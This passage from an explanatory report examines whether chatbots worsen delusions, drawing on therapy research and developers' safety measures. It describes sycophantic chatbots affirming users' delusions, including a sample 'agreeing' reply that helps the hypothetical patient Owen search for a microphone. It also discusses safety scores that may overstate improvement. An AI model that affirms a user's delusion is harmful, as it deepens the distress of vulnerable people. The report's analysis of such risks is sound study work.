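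Studies that followed people from before they fell ill would rely less on memory and old notes. A sample of ordinary chatbot users would have to be very large, since at 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, 1,000 users would most likely have none in a year. If researchers instead followed 1,000 people with attenuated delusions, and one in ten developed psychosis, they would have 100 cases. Monthly ratings of conviction and records of chatbot use could show which tended to rise first. People who chose to talk to a chatbot every night might still differ from the rest in loneliness, sleep or drug use, so the study would have to measure those too.

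Changes to chatbots can help researchers separate the effects of a model's behaviour from the effects of its growing use. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, its users had to switch to another model if they wanted to keep using chatbots, and at least some did. If GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users had been causing harm, new cases should have fallen among its former users relative to people who had always used other chatbots. Such cases are so rare that the comparison would need records from a whole country or several large health systems, and the records would have to name the model each patient used.

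A randomised trial would give the clearest answer about cause. Assigning patients a chatbot that agrees with their delusions would be unethical, but many patients already use ordinary chatbots. Researchers could randomly give half of them a version that responds kindly while questioning delusional statements, and let the others continue as before. If the chatbot's replies affect how strongly patients believe their delusions, conviction should fall further, or rise less, among those using the questioning version, even if both groups spend the same number of hours talking.

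## Conversations that weaken delusions

Clinicians already use conversation to treat delusions, and their results also bear on whether a chatbot's supportive replies can strengthen a delusion. If replies affect belief, different replies should be able to weaken one. That premise would be hard to defend if no conversation could change a patient's conviction.

### How a therapist discusses a delusion

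Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking treatment that addresses the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The version adapted for psychosis includes discussing delusions, which clinicians were once advised to avoid.

Suppose that Owen, who is 95% sure there is a microphone, agrees to see a therapist. She begins with his fear and lack of sleep, which are real whether or not the microphone is. She then asks how he knows, what else he has considered, and whether anything has ever made him less sure, without telling him that he is right or arguing that he is wrong. Owen says the clicks come when he speaks.

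He and the therapist can test that. For three evenings, he tosses a coin every ten minutes to decide whether to read aloud or sit in silence, and counts the clicks. A recorder that switches on at the sound of his voice should click more while he reads, whereas a loose pipe should click about as often either way. Before he starts, she asks what he would conclude from each result. If he says that equal counts would only mean the couple had turned the recorder off, he would learn nothing from the test, so they look for a better one.

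Owen's sister skipped this step. She opened the wall before he had said what finding only a pipe would mean, so he could decide afterwards that the couple had got there first.

In trials, CBT reduces delusions by a small amount. *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* cites meta-analyses that put the effect at about 0.3 (Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread among patients). At that size, the average patient who had CBT has milder delusions afterward than about 62% of those who did not. For comparison, CBT designed for social anxiety has an effect of 1.56.

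Metacognitive training addresses delusions less directly, by teaching patients about thinking habits such as jumping to conclusions and overconfidence. *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, a review of meta-analyses, reports an effect size of 0.47 for positive symptoms, which include hallucinations as well as delusions.

Treatment may be more effective earlier. According to *Evidence-based psychosocial interventions in schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis found that CBT reduced attenuated symptoms in people at risk of psychosis and made them less likely to develop the full illness. This fits the idea that replies influence a person most while they still have doubts, as Owen did in March.

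The Feeling Safe paper acknowledges that, by the end of treatment, standard CBT for psychosis had not produced better results than befriending, in which a therapist meets the patient regularly but chats about everyday subjects. Friendly company may therefore account for much of CBT's benefit. If so, a pleasant chatbot that talked to Owen about football might help him as much as one that asked about the microphone.

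Daniel Freeman's group designed the Feeling Safe Programme to treat persecutory delusions more effectively than earlier therapies. It works on sleep and worry, and helps patients return, without their usual defences, to situations they fear. Among 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions, conviction fell about 11 percentage points further with the programme than with befriending. Therapy can therefore weaken a delusion more than company alone does, but the effect may come more from what patients do between sessions than from what the therapist says.

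### Does contradiction drive patients away?

Many clinicians believe that arguing with a patient hardens the delusion or ends the relationship. The old hospital experiments give this some support. In one, confrontation made patients talk less rationally, and in another, corrective feedback upset some patients. In 1978 Milton, Patwa and Hafner compared confrontation with a gentler way of questioning delusions. The gentler way worked better, but they treated too few patients for the result to be conclusive.

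Corrective feedback often reduced delusional talk, and the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories weakened belief by openly arguing against it. But the believers in those dialogues had no reason to think that the chatbot was part of the conspiracy, whereas Owen might conclude that anyone who keeps insisting on the pipe is part of one.

Contradicting Owen could do harm by making him more certain of his delusion or by prompting him to end the conversation. The second danger is more plausible with chatbots. In the trials of agreeable chatbots, people tended to avoid critical advisers and distrust questioning ones. A patient annoyed with his therapist has to miss an appointment, but Owen can switch to a more agreeable chatbot in seconds. The main advantage of a gentle reply may be that he continues the conversation.

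### Talking back to a hostile voice

In AVATAR therapy, patients talk to a digital figure that answers them and that they have strong feelings about. Both are among the features that worry psychiatrists about chatbots. The psychiatrist Julian Leff invented the therapy in 2008 for people who hear distressing voices. Patients first use a computer to design a face and a voice that match the entity they believe is speaking to them. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a 70% match is good enough.

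In the therapy described in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018), the therapist sits in a separate room and speaks as herself or, through the software, as the avatar. In the first few sessions, the avatar repeats the threats and insults that the patient usually hears, while the therapist encourages him to answer back. In later sessions, the avatar gradually gives way and acknowledges the patient's strengths. The avatar speaks for only 10 to 15 minutes of each session, and the patient takes home a recording.

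Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to six weekly sessions of AVATAR therapy or the same amount of supportive counselling. All had heard distressing voices for at least a year despite treatment, and they had been ill for 20 years on average. After 12 weeks, the average severity score, out of 44, had fallen from 29.6 to 22.8 with AVATAR therapy and from 30.5 to 27.5 with counselling, a large effect (d = 0.8). By 24 weeks the groups no longer differed significantly, because the AVATAR group had kept its gains and the counselling group had continued to improve.

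The second trial, AVATAR2, involved 345 people at four sites in England and Scotland. They received usual care alone, usual care with about six sessions of AVATAR therapy, or usual care with about 12 sessions, with the later sessions based on the patient's life history. The table shows how much lower distress about voices was in each therapy group than in the group receiving usual care alone, on a scale from 0 to 20.

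| Version | After 16 weeks | After 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.05 points (d = 0.38) | 0.62 points (d = 0.22), not significant |
| Extended | 1.60 points (d = 0.58) | 1.06 points (d = 0.38), not significant |

*Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy* (Opper, Henges and colleagues, 2026) combined eight trials with 978 participants. The therapy seems to reduce the severity of voices, but part of the benefit fades. The effect was 0.40 at the end of treatment and 0.25 about three months later. Six of the eight trials had a high risk of bias, but the other two included most of the participants and gave similar results.

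The evidence on delusions is less consistent. AVATAR therapy had no significant effect on them in the 2018 trial. In AVATAR2, the extended version reduced distressing persecutory beliefs, with effect sizes of 0.57 at 16 weeks and 0.68 at 28 weeks, about twice the usual figure for CBT. These beliefs were one of many secondary outcomes, and the true effect at 28 weeks could plausibly be anywhere from trivial to very large. Only 58% of the patients assigned to the extended version completed it.

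The different comparison groups may explain the difference between the trials' results. In the 2018 trial the comparison group had counselling, while in AVATAR2 it had no additional therapy. If any sustained, attentive conversation reduces delusions, AVATAR therapy would look effective only in the second trial. The extra sessions and the attention to patients' lives may also explain the difference.

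AVATAR therapy shows that a conversation partner can respond to a person, and matter to them, without making them worse. The avatar yields to the patient, as a sycophantic chatbot does, but it gives up its power over him, whereas a chatbot that yields to Owen gives up the pipe as an explanation. The avatar also speaks in character as the patient's persecutor, which many tests of chatbots would count as going along with a delusion. The patient knows that a therapist is speaking, and the therapist decides where the conversation goes and when it stops. The therapy does not show that an unsupervised chatbot could safely play the same part, or that a treatment for voices would work as well for a fixed belief.

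### Three replies to Owen

Suppose in June Owen writes to a chatbot: "They took the microphone out before my sister came, and now it's somewhere else. Where should I look?" The table gives three possible replies. Nobody has tested them against one another, so their effects are predicted from research on reinforcement, belief and therapy.

| Approach | Reply | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "That would explain why she found only a pipe. Start with the smoke alarm and the sockets, and search quietly so they don't hear you." | Removes the best evidence against the belief and starts a habit of checking |
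| Contradicting | "There is no microphone and there never was. Your sister found a loose pipe. You are ill and need to see a doctor." | Might work at 30%; at 95%, likely to end the conversation or make him suspect the chatbot |
| Clinical | "It must be frightening to feel listened to at home. I can't tell from here what the noise is. What makes you surest that they took something out? Before you search, could you go through that with your sister or a doctor?" | Adds no support, may raise a small doubt and brings in another person |

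The agreeing reply harms Owen by protecting his conviction rather than strengthening it, since he no longer has to explain why his sister found nothing. It also prompts him to look inside sockets, and if he finds nothing there, he can ask for another list.

The contradicting reply is probably accurate, but the chatbot cannot check inside the wall, and Owen can fairly point that out. He has also already heard about the pipe and has an answer ready. In March, a less blunt statement of the same facts could have been enough to change his mind, because people with psychosis seem to revise weakly held beliefs quite readily.

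The clinical reply has a weakness too, because people often take neutral replies as approval. Owen could read "I can't tell from here" as "you may be right". A therapist would notice this from his next remark or his expression. She would also remember to ask about the coin-toss test a week later, and she could arrange urgent help if he had stopped sleeping or begun to talk about confronting the couple. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts clinicians, who are trained to challenge distorted beliefs gently, with chatbots that affirm users and seldom test their claims against reality.

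A sudden change of approach could also confuse someone whose chatbot has agreed with him for weeks. In the tests with the invented user Lee, Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often took responsibility for earlier replies, so that the correction would not seem like a betrayal. For Owen, such a reply might begin, "I treated the microphone as real earlier, and I had no way of knowing that." His familiarity with the chatbot, which made its agreement persuasive, could then help him accept the correction.

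### What developers have changed

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. Under the company's revised published rules, its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. OpenAI also began redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

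OpenAI measured the effect on conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems in three ways, which give very different impressions of its size.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from difficult conversations in actual use | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies to difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |
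| Automated scoring of over 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | Replies meeting the standard rose from 27% to 92% |

In the automated evaluation, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The clinicians found a reduction less than half as large. Some of the gap may come from the different comparison models and conversations, but the gap is still a reason not to quote the automated score alone. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time across the three areas OpenAI tested, which also included suicide and emotional reliance.

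OpenAI published an example of the behaviour it wanted. A user writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply acknowledges that he is scared, then tells him, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that stress can make ordinary things seem hostile, takes him through a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a professional or someone he trusts.

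This reply is warmer than the contradicting reply to Owen, but it still contradicts the delusion outright and never asks the user how he knows, as a CBT therapist probably would have. The denial is easier to defend here because planes cannot insert thoughts, whereas neighbours can plant microphones. A clear statement may also be kinder than a careful question to someone in a panic at night. The reply ends by inviting him to keep talking, which could give him company until help arrives but could also keep him awake.

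Later changes address problems that single replies do not reveal. By February 2026, OpenAI was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates intended to detect subtle signs of risk that emerge over time. This is a sensible target, because the models tested in psychosis-bench handled hints particularly poorly. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) described a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may alert if its systems and reviewers detect a serious concern. Owen would have to nominate his sister before he began to suspect her.

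OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor in every safety evaluation. It describes clear gains in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the danger is apparent only from the whole exchange. These gains may not extend to delusions, because a model can learn to recognise a threat without learning to question the belief behind it.

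*Protecting the wellbeing of our users* explains that Anthropic uses automated audits to test its Claude models for "encouragement of user delusion". Anthropic publishes the results as relative scores, so readers can compare the models but can't tell how often any of them encourages a delusion. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests that included user wellbeing. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to earlier models but gave some worse replies about suicide and self-harm, which it largely corrected by changing the standing instructions on its website. Because each company sets its own tests, *DelusionEval* remains a better way to compare their models.

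### Do better scores mean less harm?

Developers test chatbots by grading their replies. If the psychiatric argument is right, a lower rate of bad replies should mean less harm, but how much less depends on how the harm occurs.

Suppose that a chatbot used to endorse a delusion in 20% of its replies, and an update cuts this by 65%, to 7%. The rates are invented, but the reduction matches OpenAI's estimate. Someone who sends 40 delusional messages would now receive about three endorsements instead of eight. If conviction grows a little with each one, he is much better off. But the chance that he receives at least one is:

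1 − 0.93⁴⁰ = 95%

If one memorable reply is enough, such as "You're not crazy", the update protects hardly anyone who talks for that long.

How companies choose test conversations adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI says its offline tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Measurements from actual use can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. Neither the tests nor these measurements cover people after they leave. If Owen moves to a more agreeable chatbot after ChatGPT questions the microphone, ChatGPT's figures improve even though he is no better off.

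A reply can also meet a company's rules without helping. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's mental health measures check whether the model violated a policy rather than whether the reply helped or harmed the user. The contradicting reply to Owen would probably pass such a check, since it doesn't endorse the delusion and recommends a doctor. OpenAI also has a stake in the results. It sets the standard and reports the scores itself, and in early 2026 a California court combined multiple mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

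No one seems to have published a trial measuring conviction in people with delusions, which would answer the question more directly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 relevant papers up to 2026, but only seven focused on AI psychosis, and it describes that research as heavily conceptual. The encouraging results with a more cautious GPT-5 came from simulated users, not patients.

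The first such evidence may come from AVATAR therapy. In 2024, Garety and colleagues wrote that work would soon begin on AI systems that could voice the avatars, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. A trial of such a system would show how people with psychosis respond to a language model designed to help them. It would need to measure how strongly patients believe their delusions, as well as how much their voices distress them, and to compare the AI with both a human therapist and usual care.
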